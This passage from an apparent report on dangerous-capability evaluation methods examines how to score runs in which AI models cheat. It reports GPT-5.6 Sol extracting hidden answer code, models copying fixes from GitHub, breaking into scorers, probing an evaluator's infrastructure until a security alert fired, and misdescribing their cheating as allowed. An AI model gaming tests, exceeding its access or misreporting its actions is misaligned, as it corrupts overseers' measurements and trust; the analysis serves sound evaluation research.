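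Counting the runs as failures gives the share of runs in which the model did the task as intended. This may underestimate A, which might have solved some of those 20 tasks properly if there had been no shortcut. Discarding them amounts to assuming that A would have succeeded in half of the 20, the same rate as in the other 80. This overestimates A if it mostly took shortcuts when it was stuck. Counting them as successes gives the share of runs in which A got the result by any means.

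When out-of-scope successes are rare, how they are scored hardly affects an average. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, gives a run zero if the model cheated intentionally and the cheating affected the work it submitted. This rule changed the scores of 8 out of 2,912 runs and did not change any model's rank.

A few such runs can still determine the highest score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examined 312 runs by coding agents, ten of which broke a rule about what data the agents could use. The seven highest scores in the study all came from those ten. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the differences between the setups' averages. Elicitation in dangerous-capability tests often means making several attempts and keeping the best one, which may be the one that broke a rule.

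### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the choice of scoring convention changed one model's result by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

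METR reports results on these tasks as a time horizon. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work by itself. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

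To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rates:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

METR calculated the horizon under all three conventions:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
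|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. That would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A horizon of 270 hours would be nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

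The results differ so much partly because the horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. METR's March note on the method (2026) describes about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours comes from extending the curve to nine times the length of the longest task. According to the same note, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 when METR left out the publicly available tasks, and a handful of tasks accounted for almost all of the change. METR had no evidence of cheating in that case.

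Results on long tasks strongly affect the curve. As a simplified example, suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 10 hours. If the evaluator also counts cheating runs as successes, and this raises the rate on the 16-hour tasks from 40% to 70%, the curve becomes much flatter and the horizon rises to about 91 hours, roughly nine times as long.

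METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. All of them depend on which runs it detected as cheating and how it treated those runs. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that figure extends to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives a figure far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The 11.3-hour figure has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the possibility that METR chose the wrong convention for treating these runs.

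METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This may well be right, but METR based it mostly on evidence from outside the test, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### An attempt is not a success

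METR's results show how much cheating can affect a score. In its July 2026 study, AISI instead examined how often models try to cheat in its cyber tests. It defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule in order to reach the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit.

AISI used a language model to read the full sequence of the tested model's reasoning and actions, and to label both individual actions and whole runs. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many cases it missed. Since the monitor may still miss some, AISI treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

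The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the other models also had about 475 runs each, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably not due to chance, but the gaps among the three OpenAI models could be. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

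These are the percentages of runs in which AISI found that models attempted to cheat. Many attempts fail, so a model can have a high attempt rate and an accurate score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat. The Decoder describes the figures as the percentages of runs in which models "cheated", which could give the mistaken impression that their scores were inflated by the same amounts.

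The attempt rate limits how much the scoring convention can change the success rate. Counting out-of-scope successes as successes rather than failures raises the rate by the share of runs with such a success, which can't exceed the share of runs with an attempt. For GPT-5.4, the difference could be at most 14 percentage points even if every detected attempt had succeeded. Attempts that the monitor missed could add to this.

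An evaluator who discards runs can also distort the score by confusing attempts with successes. Suppose that in 15 of model A's 40 failures, the model tried a shortcut that didn't work. If the evaluator discards every run with an attempt, 65 runs remain, and A scores 40 out of 65, or 62%. That is higher than the 60% it gets when every out-of-scope success counts in its favor, because the discarded runs include those 15 failures.

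*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines a score of this kind, the "hack-free win rate", as the chance that an agent wins a game given that it did not trigger a hack. The score describes how well an agent performs when it plays fairly, but as a measure of overall ability it can favor an agent that cheats in the games it would have lost anyway. The paper also defines a hack rate, which would reveal such cheating.

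Other researchers label the stages of cheating separately. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), an attempt includes probing for solution files and mostly doesn't affect the outcome. An exploit is a strategy for passing the checks without making the intended repair, and it counts as successful only if the agent also received credit for the task. CAISI's reviewing models similarly add an "unintended solution" flag when cheating led directly to a success. Only runs with that flag need rescoring, though cheating in other runs is still worth reporting as behavior.

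### When the rules are unclear

AISI also asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged an action that met AISI's definition of cheating, they often described it as allowed. AISI suggests that some of these answers may reflect misunderstanding.

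OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol fits this explanation. According to Transformer, the company attributed some of the model's unwanted behavior to "interpreting user instructions too permissively." A model that treats anything not forbidden as allowed will use an undeclared channel whenever it helps. But misunderstanding doesn't explain every case, because AISI observed models considering whether an action would be cheating and then taking it anyway.

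A copied answer shouldn't count as a success, however vague the instructions were, because, as with leaked files, whether the model earned its score is a separate question from whether it broke a rule. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes this distinction by sorting passing runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes in which the model exploited the benchmark or misrepresented its work, and unearned passes without enough evidence of either.

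Unclear rules also make the failure convention a less fair way to compare models. Suppose the instructions for models A and B didn't mention web search. A took the silence as permission and looked up 20 answers, while B took it as a prohibition and worked through nearly everything itself. Counting A's lookups as failures gives B the lead, but some of that lead may come from how the models interpreted the instructions. CAISI warns that a test with ambiguous rules can measure how readily models exploit the ambiguity as well as how capable they are.

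The best remedy is to clarify the rule, close the channel if possible, and rerun the affected tasks. If the evaluator can't do this, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single score. With the shortcut closed, A might have failed all 20 of the tasks it looked up or solved all of them, so its in-scope score could be from 40% to 60%. If it also wasted effort on shortcuts in 15 of its failures, it might have solved those tasks too, which raises the upper limit to 75%. B's range is 48% to 50%, assuming none of its failures involved a shortcut attempt, so we can't tell from these runs which model is better at the task.

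CAISI's rewritten instructions for CVE-Bench show how hard it can be to write a clear rule. The old instructions were too broad because they prohibited reading the target's source code, and incomplete because they didn't require the model to use the specified flaw to cause the effect.

| Action | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Download and inspect the target's source code | prohibited | allowed |
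| Look up detailed analyses of the flaw or ready-made attack code | prohibited | prohibited |
| Cause the required effect without using the flaw | not mentioned | ends the task and counts as a failure |

The last row matters most for scoring. Under the old instructions, a model that overloaded the server caused the required effect without breaking any stated rule, so an evaluator who marked the run as a failure would have been applying a rule the model was never given. The new instructions state both the requirement and the consequence. They also reduced false alarms from CAISI's transcript reviewers, presumably because the reviewing models had been judging runs by the same ambiguous rules.

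CAISI suggests that when violations are rare, evaluators may be able to find and discard the affected runs by hand. When they are common, a language model could check every run and mark violations as failures. Choosing the method this way is practical for a single model, but it can distort a comparison if evaluators choose separately for each model. Discarding B's 2 out-of-scope successes while counting A's 20 as failures would give B a 9-point lead, larger than its lead under any single convention. Evaluators should choose a convention before the test and apply it to every model.

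### Is an out-of-scope success still evidence of danger?

Counting these runs as failures seems odd in a dangerous-capability test, because real attackers don't follow an evaluator's rules. A model that can't break into the target but breaks into the scoring system has still shown some hacking ability. Recording only a failure could make the model look safer than it is, and a company might then release it with too few protections, as could happen after an overly restrictive test.

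This objection is right that the run can contain important evidence, but that doesn't make it a success at the original task. If the model copied the answer from a published solution, it showed that it could search, which would be little help against a target with no published solution. If it broke into the scoring system, it may have shown hacking skill, but against a different target of unknown difficulty. Counting either as a success would credit the model with a skill the run didn't demonstrate.

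If a model extracts the hidden answer to a task that would take a person 16 hours, and the evaluator counts a success, the result enters the time-horizon estimate as evidence that the model can do 16 hours of skilled work. Extracting the answer might have taken a person 20 minutes. The extraction could still be worrying, but the length of the original task is the wrong measure of it.

Some out-of-scope routes would also be available to a real attacker. A model that overloads a server in CVE-Bench has shown that it can disrupt that server, though not that it can use the specified flaw, and the difference might not matter to a real victim. If the evaluator is worried about disruption by any method, the scope was too narrow and the next test should allow other methods. The evaluator should still report how often the model used the flaw in the original test.

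All three conventions would score one of the most serious cases in AISI's study as an ordinary failure, because the model never solved the task. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to get around this that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. To preserve this evidence, evaluators would have to report the model's actions separately from its score.

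An evaluator could therefore publish the outcomes separately and let readers calculate whichever score they need. For model A, the full results might be:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| In-scope success | 40 |
| Success by looking up a published answer | 17 |
| Success by breaking into the scoring system | 3 |
| Failure after an out-of-scope attempt | 15 |
| Failure without such an attempt | 25 |

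The most defensible headline score is 40%, because it includes only what the model demonstrated. A low headline score isn't enough to call the model safe, though. The three break-ins may matter more to a release decision than the 17 lookups, and they should be investigated separately.

They don't give a reliable rate of 3%, because the model could break in only where the test happened to have a weakness, and it may not have tried in every run. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating as a behavior, has a similar limitation, because a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the benchmark's designers planted. To find out how well model A can break into systems like the scorer, the evaluator would need a new test with an isolated copy of the scorer as the permitted target.

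## How far do differences in access distort comparisons between reported results?

Two evaluators can use the same benchmark, model and scoring convention and still run different tests. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline. It learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting.

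The mismatch probably had little effect on the scores in that case, since the two answers that CAISI caught o3 looking up are worth only 0.4 percentage points. But CAISI didn't measure how much models gained legitimately from installing software, and a reader comparing the two sets of scores would not have known that the conditions differed.

Evaluators also choose different scaffolds, and researchers have studied the effect of that choice much more than the effect of access.

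### Scores that move with the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often affects an agent's score more than the model does, at least on long tasks and among models of similar ability. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models under SEAL. The figures come from a leaderboard run by the company Morph. Nobody changed one feature at a time, so we can't tell which difference between the scaffolds mattered.

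Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models that had similar scores on a public coding leaderboard. They built three scaffolds: one with no retries or checks, one that compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and one that also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice with each scaffold. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under the same scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance of a model's scores across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance of a scaffold's scores across models.

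Dan and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in their audit of SWE-Bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models with three existing scaffolds on 642 tasks. One scaffold offered only a shell, and the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between attempts at the same task.

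### Why 0.3% and 7.8 times can both be right

The two numbers measure different things. Zhang and colleagues compared two variances of average scores, while Dan and colleagues divided up the variance of individual attempts, each of which either passes or fails. If p is the overall success rate, the variance of individual attempts is p(1 − p), and the scaffold's share is

share = variance of the scaffolds' average success rates / p(1 − p)

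The scaffold's share of the variance is small even for effects that most evaluators would care about. Suppose two scaffolds are used equally often and succeed on 45% and 55% of attempts. Each rate is 0.05 from the overall rate of 0.5, so the scaffold explains 0.05² / 0.25, or 1%, of the variance. The share is this small because knowing the scaffold does little to help predict whether a single attempt will succeed.

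Both papers report enough scores to put their results on the same scale. The variance shares below for Zhang and colleagues are calculated from their published averages.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | three with similar scores | three, one clearly weaker |
| Scaffolds | from bare to elaborate | three existing scaffolds |
| Gap between best and worst model average | 1.8 points | 8.5 points |
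| Gap between best and worst scaffold average | 10 points | 3 points |
| Model's share of variance | 0.02% | 2.7% |
| Scaffold's share of variance | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The model shares differ by a factor of more than a hundred and the scaffold shares by only about two, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from which models the researchers chose. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores, which is a fair way to study the top of a leaderboard but guarantees that the model will seem to matter little. Adding a fourth, weaker model that scored 35%, 40% and 45% with the three scaffolds would have made the variance between models about 3.5 times the variance between scaffolds, instead of about an eighth of it.

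The range also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Including a deliberately bare one widens it, while established products probably all have the basic features that the bare one lacks. Two of the models that Dan and colleagues tested also solved at least 96% of the tasks with nearly every scaffold, which left little room for one scaffold to do better than another. Neither number therefore measures how much scaffolds matter in general.

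Comparisons between scaffolds also need a check on ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models with three widely used scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run. Switching the model changed 26%. On a set of 445 tasks, the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve scaffold comparisons.

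Liu and Han cite an earlier experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Variation of that size casts some doubt on the six changes of rank that Zhang and colleagues found when they switched scaffolds, some of which depend on a lead of half a point on 100 tasks. The ten-point rise from the barest scaffold to the fullest is harder to dismiss, because all three models improved at each step.

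Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold. With one model, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. METR would probably call this a spurious failure. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one other scaffold on the hard tasks. An evaluator who uses one scaffold for every model may therefore unknowingly put some models at a disadvantage.

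A scaffold can also affect results through the number of tokens it uses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks with two models. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, which could mostly be due to chance, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. If a test gives every agent the same token budget, an agent whose scaffold uses more tokens may run out long before the others.

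### Did these studies change what the model could reach?

Differences in access mostly didn't distort these comparisons. Liu and Han blocked all network access except the connection to the model, and Dan and colleagues did the same while the agents were working. Every scaffold had the same project files. The scaffolds differed in whether the model opened a file with a special tool or a shell command, how much of its earlier work stayed in the context, and what happened after an error. Zhang and colleagues also varied context management and error recovery. A small difference between scaffolds in these studies doesn't show how much a model would gain from web search or a set of biology papers.

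The comparison between SEAL and Claude Code is less clear, because different scaffolds can provide different channels. In Jain's tests, restricting access lowered another Claude model's score on the same benchmark by 14 points. A difference in access could therefore account for the entire 9.5-point gap between the two Opus 4.5 scores, but the leaderboard figures don't show whether it did.

Changing a model's access can affect results much more than changing its scaffold. Before they closed the network, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost successes are 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, while scaffold averages in the same paper differed by 3 points.

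Some of those 114 tasks might have failed on a second run anyway, since agents don't always repeat a success. But Dan and colleagues also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark. Blocking leaks there turned 186 of one model's successes into failures and only 15 failures into successes, which is more one-sided than random variation would normally be.

Similarly, in Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and started again offline. They don't report how much the scores would have changed. That rate is much higher than in o3's runs on the same benchmark, where CAISI found two lookups. The mismatch in internet access made almost no difference to CAISI's 2025 comparison, but a similar mismatch could have a large effect now.

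Giving every model the same access doesn't fully remove the distortion. In a later check by Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs with an open network. If a model that copies often and a model that rarely copies both have internet access, their scores reflect different mixtures of programming and searching, so the difference between them doesn't measure programming ability alone.

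The effect of blocking network access can also depend on the scaffold. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, so its search tools fail offline unless someone installs the program beforehand, as Liu and Han did. Some scaffolds run web tools outside the sandbox, and Dan and colleagues had to disable those separately. A test described as "offline" can therefore leave one scaffold with a broken search tool and another with working web search.

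These experiments mostly used coding tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests. Vats and Golev included six security tasks, but each scaffold solved one or two of them in twelve attempts, which is far too few to compare. DRYLAB-Bench, the biological design test discussed earlier, is more relevant because it compared models with and without specialized software.

How much access affects results probably depends on the kind of test. On a short biology question with no tools, there is little for a scaffold to organize, but adding web search could supply the missing fact. On a long cyber exercise, the scaffold determines what the model remembers and whether it recovers from errors, so both the scaffold and web search should matter.

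### What OpenAI and its outside testers report

A system card is an AI company's published report on a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's own dangerous-capability tests and summarizes those of two outside groups, Irregular and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The table shows the access OpenAI reports for each test. "Barred" means OpenAI reports the channel as unavailable.

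| Test | Web access | Files or data | Code and other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | |
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | not stated | images with some questions | not stated |
| ProtocolQA, tacit-knowledge questions, TroubleshootingBench | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | open | 5,000 labeled sequences | Python |
| SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | not stated | measurements for about half the mutations | not stated |
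| Coronavirus–ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | not stated | not stated | "existing tools", not listed |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | not stated | genomes and earlier observations | Python, sequence tools and biology models |
| SecureBio's virology tests | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| **Cyber** | | | |
| ExploitBench | not stated | source code and the published repair | development and debugging tools |
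| ExploitGym | barred | source code and a compiled target | open, but no package installation |
| SRE-Bench | not stated | compiled programs; source code barred | not listed |
| OpenAI's expert-led tests | open | source code and builds | research tools and up to 64 helper agents |
| Irregular's three sets of tests | barred | not stated | not stated |

OpenAI mentions web access in its description of only one of its eight current biology tests. It says that it tried different scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", and that its scores are a lower bound on what a model might do. It also mentions tool calls in passing when discussing costs, but doesn't make clear whether the virology questions involved any.

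Differences in access matter less for some tests than for others. TroubleshootingBench uses laboratory procedures that aren't available online, so search would probably help only with background knowledge. ProtocolQA inserts errors into well-known published procedures, so a model with web access might find the original and look for the difference, which is much easier than recognizing the error from experience.

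A similar problem affects OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI restricted it to flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends, so that the model couldn't have learned about them in training. But a model with web search could read about them during the test, and OpenAI doesn't say whether search was available, so we can't be sure how much of the result came from the weights.

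Developers sometimes mark access more clearly. Anthropic (2026) labeled one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on Humanity's Last Exam "with tools". It later lowered that score from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases of cheating with better checks. The label is more useful here than the correction, because readers can see from it that they shouldn't compare the score with one from a model that answered without tools.

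Even when an evaluator clearly states that a channel was barred, the statement describes the intended setup, and Irregular's earlier mistake shows that the actual setup can differ. The claim is more trustworthy if the evaluator also reports trying the connection and finding it blocked.

### Which comparisons hold?

The most reliable comparisons are between models that the same evaluator tested in the same way. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set of cyber tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models had the same sandbox and budget, this is strong evidence of improvement, even though both might have solved more with web access. On the AAV test, which measures how well a model predicts the behavior of virus-shell variants, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, which suggests no improvement.

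Comparisons between an old report and a new one are riskier, even when both come from the same company. OpenAI has changed the scoring and software for ExploitBench since it published the GPT-5.6 Sol card, and it says the changes raise scores slightly. It also replaced the grader for SEC-Bench Pro, another cyber test. A reader who compares Sol's score from the old card with Astra's from the new one would mistake some of the effect of these changes for progress. It's better to take both scores from the new card where OpenAI provides them.

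ExploitGym has the same weakness that CAISI found in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used an updated version that keeps the model offline and prevents it from installing packages. A score from the original version could appear under the same benchmark name even though the model had more access during the test.

A leak can also invalidate a comparison within one report. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to identify the working protein among five candidates without being told that only one worked. OpenAI found that some interim versions had inferred there was only one from the name of a setting in the test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0%, but OpenAI doesn't say whether Sol used the clue, so Sol could have scored higher partly because it used the clue and Astra didn't.

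Results from different evaluators can look further apart than they are. OpenAI reports 55.8% for Astra on SecureBio's virology questions, or 63.1% if refusals count as successes. SecureBio, which excludes refusals, reports 57.8% on what appears to be the same test. The difference between OpenAI's two figures implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding those questions raises OpenAI's lower figure to 55.8 / (100 − 7.3), or about 60.2%. The remaining 2.4-point gap could easily be due to chance on a 322-question test, or to SecureBio testing a slightly earlier version of the model.

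Comparisons between companies are harder because they often use different tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's decision about chemical and biological risk, explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as significantly helpful to people with basic technical training. Anthropic therefore focuses on whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. OpenAI also treats Astra as able to help novices and has separate tests for whether it can help experts.

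We can't tell from these similar conclusions which company's model is more dangerous. The newest automated test that MCNAIR identifies in Anthropic's expert category is an RNA design task, which isn't among OpenAI's tests. Even if both companies used that task, their scores would be comparable only if the models had similar software, data and time.

Developers can also use comparisons to extend a safety judgment from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and refers to Anthropic's earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Such reasoning depends on testing both models with equivalent tools. If an evaluator gave the older model better tools, the newer one could seem no more capable even if it was more capable.

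### When access could change a threshold decision

OpenAI's tests of whether a model can help novices show that a difference in access can change the result of one test without changing the overall decision. Astra scored 41.4% on ProtocolQA, or 45.4% with refusals counted as successes, below OpenAI's warning level of 54%. If the model had no web access, adding it might have raised the higher score by the 9 or so points needed to reach that level, since the procedures are public. But Astra was above the warning level on the other three tests, and OpenAI already treats it as "High" risk in biology. Knowing whether the model had web access would matter much more to a company whose decision depended on this test alone.

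OpenAI set the warning level by testing 19 scientists, but doesn't say whether they could search the web. The comparison would understate the model's ability relative to theirs if only the scientists had search, and overstate it if only the model did.

Other choices can matter more than access. On the tacit-knowledge questions, Astra's score rises from 63.3% to 90% when refusals count as successes, which takes it past the 80% warning level. OpenAI's treatment of refusals therefore determines whether the score passes that level, whatever the model had access to. The 90% is a cautious upper limit because it assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly.

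For its higher "Critical" level in biology, OpenAI relies on four tests of whether a model could help experts, and Astra stayed below the warning level on all four. The AAV result is fairly reassuring because the model had search and Python and still scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. The SHP2 result is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't state which tools were available. Astra scored 0.40 against a warning level of 0.60, so better tools would have to raise its score by half to change the outcome. That is a large gap, but OpenAI describes these warning levels as preliminary and difficult to set.

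The cyber decision came closer to depending on the test setup. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents, and it succeeded against a widely used browser and an operating system. Irregular barred public internet access in its tests and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Someone with only Irregular's results might reasonably have decided that Astra had not reached the Critical level.

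We can't attribute this difference to web access, because the two groups used different targets, and probably different scaffolds and amounts of time. The flaws were previously unknown, so Astra couldn't have looked them up, although it could have read about related techniques. To measure the effect of web access, OpenAI would have to repeat its tests with the web blocked and everything else unchanged, including the targets, the helper agents and the time limit.

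## What do rules and guides require evaluators to allow and disclose?

OpenAI has signed a European code of practice in which companies promise to give a model realistic tools when they test it for serious risks. But OpenAI's system card doesn't make clear whether GPT-6 Astra had web access in most of the company's biology tests. The promise covers how companies run the tests. Guidance on what evaluators should tell readers afterwards comes mostly from other documents, which are less demanding.

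### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's overview, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the part on safety and security.

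The promise about tools is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

In Appendix 3.2 of the chapter, signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating a model, for example by adapting its tools, scaffolding and computation at run time. At a minimum, their elicitation has to match what the relevant attackers could do, and the test has to match how signatories expect people to use the model, for instance with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

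These are the attacker and product rules for deciding when to stop adding tools, and a signatory has to satisfy both. The product rule alone would allow a closed test of the open-weight model discussed earlier, but the code also requires the evaluator to supply the attacker's tools.

The code's version of the product rule is also broader than the one discussed earlier. It covers products that the company has planned or considered, so a company can't leave search out of the test just because it will add the feature later. It also covers uses of similar models that the company knows about, unless it can rule out the same uses of its own model. This addresses much of the worry that a product will change after the test.

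| Channel | What the two minimums settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval index | include one if the product has it or the attacker could build it | which documents it holds, how recent they are, and whether any contains an answer |
| Mounted filesystem | give the model file access like the product's or the attacker's | which files belong there, which the model may change, and what the evaluator deletes between attempts |
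| Tool call | include equivalent tools, possibly including other AI models | what the network allows, and how to score a model that goes outside the scope |

Appendix 3.2 mentions tools and scaffolding but not indexes or files by name. The duty probably still applies to them, because an index is part of the scaffold if software adds passages automatically and a tool if the model sends its own queries.

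### Where the code is unclear

The duty mainly guards against scores that are too low. An evaluator could give a model the same index its product has, leave an answer key in it, and still match the expected tools. The only basis for objecting to that test would be Appendix 3.1, which requires internal validity as well as external validity and reproducibility. The appendix doesn't explain how to balance these requirements.

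It is also unclear which of an attacker's resources count as "elicitation capabilities". Skill at writing prompts and building scaffolds clearly counts. A subscription to a private database is harder to classify because it is a possession rather than a skill. An evaluator who wants the result to set an upper limit on real misuse should include the database, or at least report that it was missing.

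Internet access is the most difficult case, because giving agents an attacker's full access can lead to incidents like AISI's in July 2026. An offline collection of saved pages would be safer, and the word "equivalent" may permit it. Under the chapter, readers should also interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. On that reading, saved pages should be enough if they contain what an attacker would look up, but not for testing whether an agent can deceive a stranger online.

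The code's minimums make more sense as requirements for the whole set of tests than for each test. A stricter reading might rule out closed tests altogether, since nearly every attacker has a search engine. A company can run some tests with web access and others without, as in Astra's cyber tests, and use the closed results to help interpret the open ones. If it ran only closed tests, it would have a much weaker case that it had met the duty.

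The duty is weaker after release. Signatories carry out the full assessment before they put a model on the market and again under conditions set out elsewhere in the chapter. In between, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves. A signatory may make new tools a trigger, but the lighter tests don't have to follow Appendix 3. So when a signatory adds a search feature to a chat model, its tests don't have to match the tools an attacker would have, unless the change also requires a full assessment.

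A company can also skip outside testing of a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. Suppose the old model scored 50 with search and the new one scores 48 without it. The new model would seem no more dangerous, even though it might score 65 with the same search tool. The company would have to notice this mismatch itself, because the list of differences it must consider includes capabilities, propensities and safety measures but not tools. A general clause about other reasonable grounds for concern might still cover the mismatch.

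### What companies write in their own frameworks

Signatories must also adopt their own safety framework. The European Commission requires it to include a high-level description of how the company assesses risks, the trigger points for lighter tests, and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't have to list the tools used in each test, so it can meet the code's requirements without disclosing whether the company's biology tests include web search.

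The company policies discussed earlier vary in what they commit companies to on tools. Microsoft makes an unusually direct commitment to use whichever tools maximize performance. OpenAI's 2021 baseline covers only what people have without the model, so an evaluator can't use it to decide which tools to give the model. Many policies in Zhang's survey barely describe the attacker, which makes any promise to match that attacker hard to check.

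The two minimums apply to companies that have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even if their own frameworks omit them. But signatories report on their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover what they send. The regulator may therefore know which tools a company used even if the company's system card doesn't list them.

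### Two guides for evaluators

The US guide, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards institute. The draft gives voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. CAISI took comments until March 31. The international network's guide of July 2026 still refers readers to the January draft, which suggests that no final version was out by then. In August, NIST (2026) released a separate draft, AI 200-2, for comment.

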